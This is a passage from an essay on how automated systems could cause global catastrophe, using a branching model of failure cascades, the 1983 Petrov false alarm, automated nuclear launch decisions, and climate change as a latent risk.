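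The branching model leads to a similar conclusion, because many cascades die out early by chance even when m is above 1. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution and m is 1.5, about 42% of cascades end by themselves, so ten in a row would do so only once in about 6,000 attempts. A record of ten small failures would therefore be good evidence against an m of 1.5. If m is 1.1, however, about 82% end by themselves, and ten in a row would do so 14% of the time, so the same record is compatible with a system that will eventually have a runaway failure.

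Most of the cases above involved ordinary software, and in most of them people could fall back on older methods. If banks and hospitals give up those methods, m rises, and past accidents become a poor guide to future ones. But m can also fall, because people learn from accidents.

Asking why each accident stopped is therefore more useful than counting them. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, apparently because its satellites had mistaken reflected sunlight for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. The fault was harmless only because the computer could not launch weapons without a human decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include a nuclear war started by a false alarm among their examples of extinction risks, with the weapons providing the leverage and a nuclear winter destroying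 the food supply.

This is probably the most direct route from a fast, narrow system to lasting global harm. The warning system would not need to design weapons, improve itself or resist its operators, because the weapons already exist. But a government would have to let the system launch them, or trust its warnings so completely that officers approved every launch it recommended. Leaders have strong reasons not to do this, although the wish to respond before enemy missiles arrive pushes them towards faster decisions.

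People burned fossil fuels on a large scale for many decades before they realised that this was changing the climate, and the effects will last for generations. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such a danger a latent risk, one that many people create together without knowing it. Climate change shows that harm without hostile intent can become global and long-lasting. But this harm built up slowly, through the actions of billions of people, and it continued after they understood it because stopping was expensive.
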